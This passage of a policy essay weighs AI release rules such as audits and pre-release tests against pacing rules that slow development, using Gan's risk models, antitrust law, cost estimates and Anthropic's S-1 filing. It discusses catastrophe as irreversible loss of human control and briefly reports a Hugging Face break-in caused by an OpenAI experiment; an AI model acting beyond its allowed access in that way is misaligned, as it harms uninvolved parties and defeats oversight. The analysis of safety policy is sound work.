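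Even if both kinds of rule needed the same monitoring, they would still be different rules. A roadside camera can catch both speeding and uninsured drivers, but speed limits and compulsory insurance are different laws.

### Operating danger and advancing danger

To judge the fourth premise, it helps to return to Gan's two sources of danger, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Operating danger builds up with each month that a model is in use. Advancing danger comes with each step to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability moves, not on how fast. If model *i* has a monthly operating danger *hᵢ* and is in use for *mᵢ* months, and the step to it carries a danger *kᵢ*, the total is

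*H* = Σ(*hᵢmᵢ* + *kᵢ*)

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that running any model carries a 0.2% risk each month and that each step to a new generation adds 1%. A generation takes six months at full speed and twelve at half speed.

| Period counted | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| The first five models | *H* = 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, or about 10% | *H* = 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, or about 16% |
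| The first five years | *H* = 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, or about 20% | *H* = 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, or about 16% |

Slowing down makes catastrophe more likely over the first five models, because each model is in use for twice as long, but less likely over the first five years, because the company takes five steps instead of ten. The first row is the relevant one for someone who expects developers to take all the steps eventually. In that case, half speed breaks even only if safety researchers use the extra time to cut both dangers by about 35% (1 − 0.11 ÷ 0.17).

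Gan's simulations support the same conclusion. They start from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research achieves nothing, fixed compute shares that stretch the dangerous period from 18 to 30 months raise that probability by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on the models used for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the shares lower the probability by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the lag ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. The magnitudes rest on guesses, but the pattern suggests that how a company uses the time matters at least as much as the delay.

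An early pause can help even if nobody learns anything from it. The company's compute keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards the company spends fewer months at each of the most dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, whereas one that starts after about month 13 raises it. The result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which people who worry about an overhang would dispute.

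The effect of release rules also depends on whether the danger comes from public use or from the company's own use. A release test reduces danger from public use if it keeps an unsafe model off the market or leads the developer to fix it. A hold that ends without any fixes only postpones that danger. Neither a test nor a hold does much about advancing danger or about danger from use inside the company, which is where the Hugging Face incident came from. However, Gan counts only an irreversible loss of human control as a catastrophe, so his figures leave out some harms that release rules are well placed to prevent, such as a customer using a model to make a biological weapon.

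A release rule can also help people learn about a model's harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that Gan cites, makes a case for adopting a technology gradually while society is still learning about its harms. A regulator could follow this idea by letting a few hospitals use a new model for six months before the rest, so that any mistake would harm fewer patients. People can learn more about harms that arise in use from a staged release than from a hold, because somebody is using the model. Development need not slow down, though the lessons may be out of date if the next model is very different.

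Amodei defends pacing on the grounds that researchers could use the time to learn from today's models. He considers these models, unlike those of 2023, an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

The purposes of the two kinds of rule overlap. Amodei also wants time for public debate. The AI Futures Project's other reasons for pacing include protecting against misuse and finding economic answers to job losses. Its nine-month lag would probably let people learn about harms from public use before a model was used to help develop its successor.

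But this overlap is mostly one-way. Slower development gives safety researchers, hospitals and legislators more time. Slower release gives hospitals and legislators time to prepare, if they know what is coming, but gives safety researchers hardly any more time before the company trains a stronger system. The fourth premise is therefore too simple. A more defensible version would say only that a rule has to restrict development to give safety researchers much more time before the next, stronger system.

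### What antitrust law treats as different

American antitrust law is useful evidence because it long predates this debate and treats the two kinds of cooperation differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification.

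Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause might fall into the second group, because in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly thinks a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company set its own timetable. According to Vinson & Elkins' *AI Antitrust Issues Checklist*, many agreements on AI safety and standards raise no antitrust concerns if companies limit their scope properly, but agreements to reduce output are unlawful even in a new industry. Embedded evaluators are simpler still, because a company can admit them without coordinating with any competitor.

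The law therefore distinguishes shared testing from slowing down together, but not release from development. Felstead counts agreements to limit the availability of products as output restrictions too, so a joint promise to hold every new model for six months would probably be about as risky as a joint promise to train more slowly. This supports the second premise, about passing a test or holding back, better than it supports the first.

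A scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead discusses, would turn a conditional development rule into an agreement among developers. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be small, but Felstead thinks one company's pause would achieve little. A formal agreement could be illegal per se. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict its rivals. The features that make the scheme work, such as verification and penalties for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

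Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies.

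Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) as evidence that courts are hostile to output limits, but the case also gives this hope a little support. The Court applied the rule of reason because college football cannot exist without some agreed rules, but it still struck the restriction down. Even a company that expected to win might not want to risk years in court and triple damages.

Cooperation on testing also faces legal uncertainty. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust worries may discourage joint evaluations of unreleased models, and notes that a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models already on the market. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, complains in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the Biden administration removed important safe harbours when it withdrew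 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and the FTC have since opened an inquiry into new guidance.

Most of the legal problem would disappear if Congress ordered the slowdown because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Antitrust law is therefore good evidence that private agreements to test and private agreements to slow down are different acts, but it does not show that slowing down is wrong. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him as saying that the most effective method is regulation of all US frontier companies. The article predicts a cartel under either approach, on the grounds that established companies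 would benefit. A statute would not answer that objection, which concerns who gains from the rules.

### Testing as a substitute, a first step or a complement

Some people propose testing AI systems instead of slowing their development. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that Americans should demand safer systems "without letting governments dictate how fast innovators can work". The Observer commentary similarly proposes checking models before release and leaving research alone. Sacks would reject this approach because he thinks testing slows development too.

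Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that AI can be made safer without slowing its development. They would avoid overregulation in the short term and build up the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. For now, this is an alternative to slowing AI development, but it could become a first step toward slowing it.

Some supporters of strict rules fear that weaker rules will be passed instead. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn that weak regulation can do as much harm as none, because it makes business as usual look legitimate. They give the example of facial recognition, which many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using. Washington state instead passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that relied on optional audits. This one case doesn't show that a ban would otherwise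 have passed, but the worry is reasonable for AI, where several federal proposals would override state laws that might be stricter.

A company could also present a release delay as a pause. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim suspected that a voluntary six-month pause might be a smokescreen for "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly".

Manheim treated monitoring and review as first steps. He wanted governments to start by registering large models and enforcing existing laws. He also wanted them to pass laws that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying systems larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body that could refuse permission. Barnett recommends transparency, mandatory reporting and perhaps resident inspectors, so that governments can still restrain AI later if they decide to. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments and companies choose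 auditors and agree on the auditors' access before any pacing rule exists.

Amodei has presented testing as a first step too. In his June essay he called for aviation-style testing immediately and preparation for more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* is less committed to slowing down. It proposes institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and give policymakers reliable information, and says decisions about pace should go through democratic processes.

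Whether a test is a first step depends on what officials learn to do by running it. A three-day test at launch gives them no practice in monitoring a training run. Embedded evaluators could give them much more, if allowed to report what they saw. Training runs may also become harder to monitor over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years (100,000 ÷ 27), and governments would have many more sites to watch. He adds that once a dangerous model exists, a country may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. If the first step examines only finished models, the second could therefore come too late to work.

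Others want both kinds of rule in the same law, as in Amodei's November plan. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) attacks that plan as self-interested. The best reason to combine the rules is that tests can reduce some of the operating danger that slower development adds.

Krueger also thinks the approaches are compatible, but he reverses the usual order. He argues that once countries had stopped the race, they could regulate AI according to their own values without worrying so much about falling behind. Manheim mostly agrees, though he replied that treaties, regulation and research can complement each other. Krueger's order looks impractical at the moment, because embedded evaluators are already at work and there is no sign of an international halt. But he identifies a problem with testing first, which is that a government that fears a close rival may never agree to a test strict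 enough to stop its own companies.

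## Who bears the costs

Rules on AI impose direct costs and delay costs. Direct costs are spending on compliance, such as audit fees, staff time, secure access for outsiders and officials' salaries. Delay costs are losses from a better model arriving late. For a leading developer, delay is almost certainly the larger cost, and it also falls on many people who have no part in compliance.

| Party | Release rule: direct costs | Release rule: delay costs | Pacing rule: direct costs | Pacing rule: delay costs |
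|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Audits, staff time and access; small next to revenue | Later income from each new model; heavy if rivals are exempt | Monitoring of chips and research; rent on any idle chips | Slower growth, with chip contracts still to pay |
| Smaller developers | None below a size threshold; noticeable just above it | Can use up a start-up's cash | None if exempt; fixed compute shares are hard to meet without customers | Little if exempt, and a chance to catch up |
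| Customers | Slightly higher prices, if developers pass costs on | Each model comes later by the same period | Less computing for customers if safety research takes it | A loss of quality that grows over time |
| Investors and chip suppliers | Very small | Somewhat lower income | Fewer chip orders under a cap on compute | Lower growth; contracts protect suppliers for a time |
| Taxpayers | Testers and officials, unless fees cover them | Slightly later tax income | Inspectors, chip monitoring, possibly subsidies | Lower tax income if growth slows |
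| People who would gain from later models | None | Months of waiting | None | Possibly years of waiting, which some won't survive |
| People exposed to the risks | None; without the rule, harm from faulty products that tests would have caught | Later access to defences that use new models | None; without the rule, harm from models that improve faster than safety research | Longer exposure to the models already in use |

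### Audit fees, staff and access

Audits of frontier developers are too new to have an established price. For more ordinary products, Renda and colleagues estimated in a 2021 study for the European Commission that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

A frontier audit needs far more expert time. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. If each cost $1 million a year in pay, computing and security, which is only a guess, the total would be $6 million. That would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, which was $35 billion according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A hundred evaluators at the same rate would cost about 0.3%.

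The developer's own staff also have to find records and answer questions. If 50 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees did nothing else, the audit would occupy about 1% of the workforce, probably including some senior people whom the company would rather have working on other things. Giving auditors access also creates a security risk that is harder to estimate, because each outsider who sees a model's architecture could leak it. The strictest audits also need tools that don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research that would make AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible and cost-effective.

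A developer that hires its own auditor pays these costs itself. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. One option is a levy on developers, with a regulator assigning the auditors. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $35 million a year from Anthropic and $500,000 from a company with revenue of $500 million. Donors may bear some of the cost for now, if nonprofits pay for their own pilots at Anthropic.

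### The fees and delays of drug approval

In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. It aims to decide on a standard application for a novel drug about a year after submission, and on a priority application after about eight months.

An equal fee would hardly matter to Anthropic. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or more than $180 million a day, so it would earn the fee back in under 40 minutes. But if a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a 30-day hold on its release would cost the company about $550 million in sales, over a hundred times the fee.

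Delay is also a large part of what drugs cost to develop. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug that wins approval, including spending on failures, and forgo roughly another $1.2 billion they could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. These figures rest on confidential company data, and other estimates are lower. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) put the median total at just under $1 billion. Neither estimate measures the cost of approval alone, because most of the delay comes from years of research and trials, some of which a careful company would do anyway.

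A drug company can recover these costs because a patent may protect its product for a decade after launch. AI models have a much shorter commercial life. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If Anthropic alone had to wait six months before each release, it could lose many of those sales to rivals. If every developer had to wait, Anthropic would lose much less, because customers would have no newer model to switch to.

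Review fees may also be a cheap way to reduce delay. Before 1992, the FDA often took two years or more to review a new drug. Congress then let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the usual time fell to about a year. In the example above, Anthropic would gain by paying $50 million to shorten a 60-day review to 30 days. Critics worry that the FDA now depends too heavily on industry money. But a company can't switch to another reviewer if it dislikes the FDA's decision, so these fees are less troubling than payments to an auditor the company chooses.

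### Smaller developers and size thresholds

Critics of regulation often argue that large companies absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. They are right about costs that don't depend on a company's size. The hypothetical $6 million audit would cost Anthropic 0.02% of its revenue, compared with 1.2% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 12% for one with $50 million.

Several AI laws and bills exempt the companies that compliance would hurt most. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act's audit duty covers only "very large" ones. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The claim that audits crush start-ups is therefore mostly wrong for these rules. It is a stronger objection to the EU AI Act and the Risk Evaluation Act, which set their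 thresholds in computing operations rather than revenue. Smaller companies will cross those thresholds as computing gets cheaper.

Fines can be harder on small companies than audits are. Over a year, the Risk Evaluation Act's minimum penalty of $1 million a day comes to about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but 73% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The EU's fines are fairer in this respect because they are set as a percentage of turnover, although an alternative of €15 million applies whenever it is higher than the percentage.

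Exempting small developers from mandatory audits may not fully protect them from the cost. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules. If governments did this, an exempt start-up might still need an audit to sell to a hospital or the armed forces.

Delay is the greater danger to a start-up. A company that has $180 million in cash and spends $10 million a month would use up a third of its money during a six-month hold on its first product, before it had any sales. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it would keep selling its older models during the hold. A release rule could reduce this problem by exempting small developers whose models are well below the frontier, or by reviewing their models first. Similarly, the FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug.

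### What Anthropic told investors about pacing

Anthropic published the filing for its stock-market listing, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026. American law requires an S-1 to disclose the main risks to investors, so companies tend to list every danger they can think of. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

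Anthropic told investors that its safeguards might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. A rule that slowed all developers equally would remove much of the risk of falling behind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company also warned that such measures could affect revenue growth, and that its directors' duty to weigh its public-benefit purpose could conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

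After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would accept the rest of its pacing agenda only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. His reading was slightly too harsh, because a month later Anthropic took two modest steps alone, the delayed pretraining run and the 14-day waiting period.

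More importantly, in his account, Anthropic's business plan centres on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A law that kept new models out of AI research would therefore restrict work the company says its future depends on. Investors who bought the shares accepted that risk, but they also gained a reason to oppose such a law.

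In a draft of the filing, Anthropic described a steady run of overlapping launches as a natural part of staying at the frontier and said that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which draws on a Reuters report. The company also called safety work resource-intensive, with an uncertain return. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. It said the call mainly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. This is consistent with the essay, but would let the company keep selling new models in the meantime.

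Investors would also bear costs if no rule existed. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports another warning from the filing: a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic could lose money because of a competitor's carelessness even if it had been careful itself, so its shareholders have a financial reason to want minimum standards for all developers.

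### Investors and chip suppliers

AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, according to Dagens PS. But Anthropic's own shares opened 34% above their $83 offer price when they began trading on 19 November, EconoTimes reports. Neither move isolates the effect of pacing, because investors were also reacting to slower growth, falling prices and new models. Anthropic's quarterly growth had dropped from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. In September, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* called the effect of the pledges on the companies' stock-market plans unclear, and the evidence since then hasn't settled it.

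Long chip contracts make rules that slow AI development more expensive for developers. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. Planned contracts and those it can cancel could almost double that total. One agreement, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a pause then left half of the chips under that agreement idle for six months, Anthropic would still owe about $9.3 billion for the idle chips.

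The contracts protect suppliers for a while, because many of the payments are due whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. After that, a cap on each company's total compute would reduce chip orders, but a rule that reserves most compute for customers would not necessarily do so. Google and Amazon are unusually exposed if pacing reduces Anthropic's income, because they own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models.

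### Whether leading companies gain from a slowdown

Some critics suspect that the leading AI companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. The claim makes some economic sense. Competition between AI companies is expensive, and Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the market lead for long. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. If every company released new models half as often, each model could earn money for twice as long. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would have to earn $167 million a month to break even in six months, but only $83 million a month to break even in a year. Companies would also have less reason to cut prices.

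The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, raised a weaker version of the same suspicion. She told the BBC that some of the warnings from AI researchers might be public relations, with both Anthropic and OpenAI approaching stock market listings, Dagens PS reports. But warning of extinction is an unusual way to attract investors, and one of the researchers who did so had just resigned from Anthropic.

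One counterargument is that a slowdown at the frontier helps developers who are behind. If a rule limited a leader with a million chips to using 5% of them, or 50,000, for capability research, a rival with 100,000 chips that was too small for the rule to cover could match that by using half of its own. The leader would lose much of the advantage it had paid for but would still be bound by its chip contracts. Customers can also leave quickly. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest buyers have no long-term contract. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there.

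If the rule did cover the small rival, the critics would have a better case. The rival could use only 5,000 chips for research, a tenth as many as the leader, and would struggle to close the gap. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70% of compute for outside customers would be even harder on a new company, which may have no customers yet and would then have to leave those chips idle. Leaders could therefore gain from a pacing rule that kept every company in its current position, but probably not from one that exempted smaller companies until they approached the frontier. The exemption would also make the rule cheaper to enforce.

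### What customers lose in Gan's model

A slowdown means worse service and later improvements for customers. Hornstein reported that the September pledges had worried some of the start-ups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their worry is understandable, because many of these start-ups build products expecting better models to arrive soon.

Gan gives the most detailed estimate of this cost, using the same model as the earlier comparisons of compute shares and risk caps. The model follows a developer from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. As before, the developer starts by giving 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up its research.

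Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces the danger from every later model:

monthly danger = (operating danger + advancing danger) × e^(−*S*)

The regulator promises to cap the monthly danger at about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. It has to make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. At the productivity that Gan calls fitted, a month of safety work at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger.

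These promises can conflict. Without any safety knowledge, the operating danger of the final model alone is 57 times the ceiling. Even with every chip in safety research, the stock of knowledge grows by at most 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so the developer needs at least

ln(57) ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17 months

to make the final model safe enough. The deadline allows 30 months in all, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the minimum rises to about 34 months, and no rule of any kind can keep both promises. The lowest productivity at which they could both hold is 0.57 of the fitted value.

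Under Gan's main policy, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then resumes its original development schedule. After that year it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat the original research programme with 12.5% of them instead of 50%. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research. Every model arrives a year late, and customers get nothing until month 30. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy works.

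A cheaper version works if the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value. Under it, the developer learns for 7.5 months, then uses 21% of its compute for capability research, 40% for safety research and 39% to serve customers.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Catastrophe risk | Service value lost over five years | Service value lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
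| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at fitted productivity | 75% at fitted productivity | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 of fitted | 8% at 0.69 of fitted; 2% at fitted | 13% | 100% |
| Cheapest version of learning first | 1.00 of fitted | 8% at fitted | 4.1% | 52% |

The five-year losses look small because the model gives far more weight to services in later years, when AI is better and compute is more plentiful. At full speed, services over five years are worth 13.65 times as much as those over two. A start-up that needs the next AI model within two years to survive could fail even if the five-year loss is only 4.1%.

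These numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Gan takes the 75% risk, the 18 months and the year's lead from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and assumes most of the rest. Estimates differ considerably across Gan's sources. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%.

Whether the policy is worth the lost services depends largely on the starting risk. Suppose a catastrophe would end all services, and the policy removes the same proportion of the danger whatever the starting level. At a 75% starting risk, customers can expect 25% of full-speed services without the policy and about 80% with it (0.92 × 0.87). At a 10% starting risk, the policy reduces the risk to about 0.6%, and customers can expect 90% without it and about 86% with it. Judged by lost services alone,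 a policy that reduces services by 13% breaks even at a starting risk of about 14%, and one that reduces them by 4.1% breaks even at a little over 4%. Both thresholds would be much lower if the calculation included lives lost.

The model also leaves out how the developer would cover its costs. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling regardless of the rule, but under the stricter policy the company has no customers for 30 months. Over that time, the SpaceXAI contract alone would cost about $93 billion at its full monthly rate. Few investors would finance this, so the policy would probably need public money or a change that let the company keep some customers.

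### Whether customers, developers or taxpayers should pay

In a companion paper, Gan asks whether compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces today's services but doesn't delay development. Taking it from capability research makes customers wait longer, both for better models and for the chips that become available to them when development is finished.

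The second wait matters only if customers can use those chips. In the baseline, capability research is the cheaper source if finishing would raise customer services by less than 34%; above that, customers are. Anthropic's filing contains mixed evidence on whether customers could use the research chips. Gan quotes its description of compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests the company could easily give those chips to customers. But Anthropic also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

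Who bears the cost also depends on how much compute already goes to research. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute once it uses more than about 64% of the total, even if customers could use all the freed chips. The company whose accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending was not for serving paying customers may be past that point, so developers might bear more of the cost than the baseline implies.

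In the model, even a moderate contribution from customers lowers the risk of catastrophe considerably. If they give up services worth about 2.1 months of the usual supply, mostly early on, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with the lower estimate. This protects much less than learning first does, but development stays on schedule.

Taxpayers pay for whatever developers and customers don't. A release rule mostly requires paying testers and officials, and fees could cover nearly all of that cost. A pacing rule needs people who can inspect research and monitor chips continuously, perhaps in other countries too. If the government used incentives to move companies out of risky research, as the Institute for Progress suggests, taxpayers could also be paying rich companies to do less of it. A levy on frontier developers would be fairer, although customers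 would pay part of it through higher prices.

### People who would gain from later models

Rules that slow AI progress could harm patients with incurable diseases, some of whom might live if AI found a treatment next year but die if it found one in three years. Drug regulation has caused this kind of harm. Beta blockers for heart disease reached American patients years after they reached British patients. But the FDA also kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Officials get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because the patients who die waiting are hard to identify.

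Bostrom makes a far-reaching version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, the condition being ageing and ordinary disease. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and could expect 1,400 years with it because they would no longer age, then it increases their life expectancy as long as the risk *p* that it kills everyone satisfies

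(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only ten years to the average life, the acceptable risk would drop to 20% (1 − 40 ÷ 50). The argument also leaves out future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. Someone who cares about them has a strong reason to accept a longer delay.

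Even on Bostrom's premises, a delay can be worthwhile, because the choice is usually between having superintelligence now and having it later. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year improves the average person's chance of reaching the long life when the new risk *p*′ satisfies

(1 − 0.0075) × (1 − *p*′) > 0.8

so the year has to lower the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. For somebody with a 10% chance of dying within the year, it would have to lower the risk by about nine points. The old and the seriously ill therefore bear most of the cost of a delay, while the young get most of the protection.

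In Gan's scenario, a year's delay reduces the risk by 67 points, which would easily justify the delay for both groups. If safety research achieved nothing, the same delay would result in tens of millions of deaths for no benefit. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

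Gan tests when to start a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability research to safety research. If early safety knowledge remains useful, an immediate pause is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated. The best pause then starts about nine months in and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. That three-point gain is fairly small, given that the developer would have to recognise the right month and actually stop.

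### People exposed to the risks if neither rule exists

Without rules, developers avoid compliance costs and customers get new models sooner, but other people face more of the danger. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for Anthropic to insure. Shareholders would lose their investment. Victims would bear any losses the company couldn't cover, unless taxpayers compensated them.

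A company has less incentive to be careful when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 billion a year, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would make sense for them to pay for much less prevention than everyone else would want. Stricter liability wouldn't fully solve this, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the remaining damage.

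Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to the rest of the public, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. An S-1 exists to protect people who buy shares, so the omission is normal. Still, those buyers get more than 90 pages of warnings and can decline the risk, while the rest of the public gets no comparable warnings and has no such choice. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School as saying that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

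The two kinds of rule would protect these people from different harms. A release test could block a model that would help a customer attack a hospital's computers. Slower development could give researchers time to find a fault in a model before the model passed it to its successors. Neither kind would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's experiment harmed a company that had no part in it.
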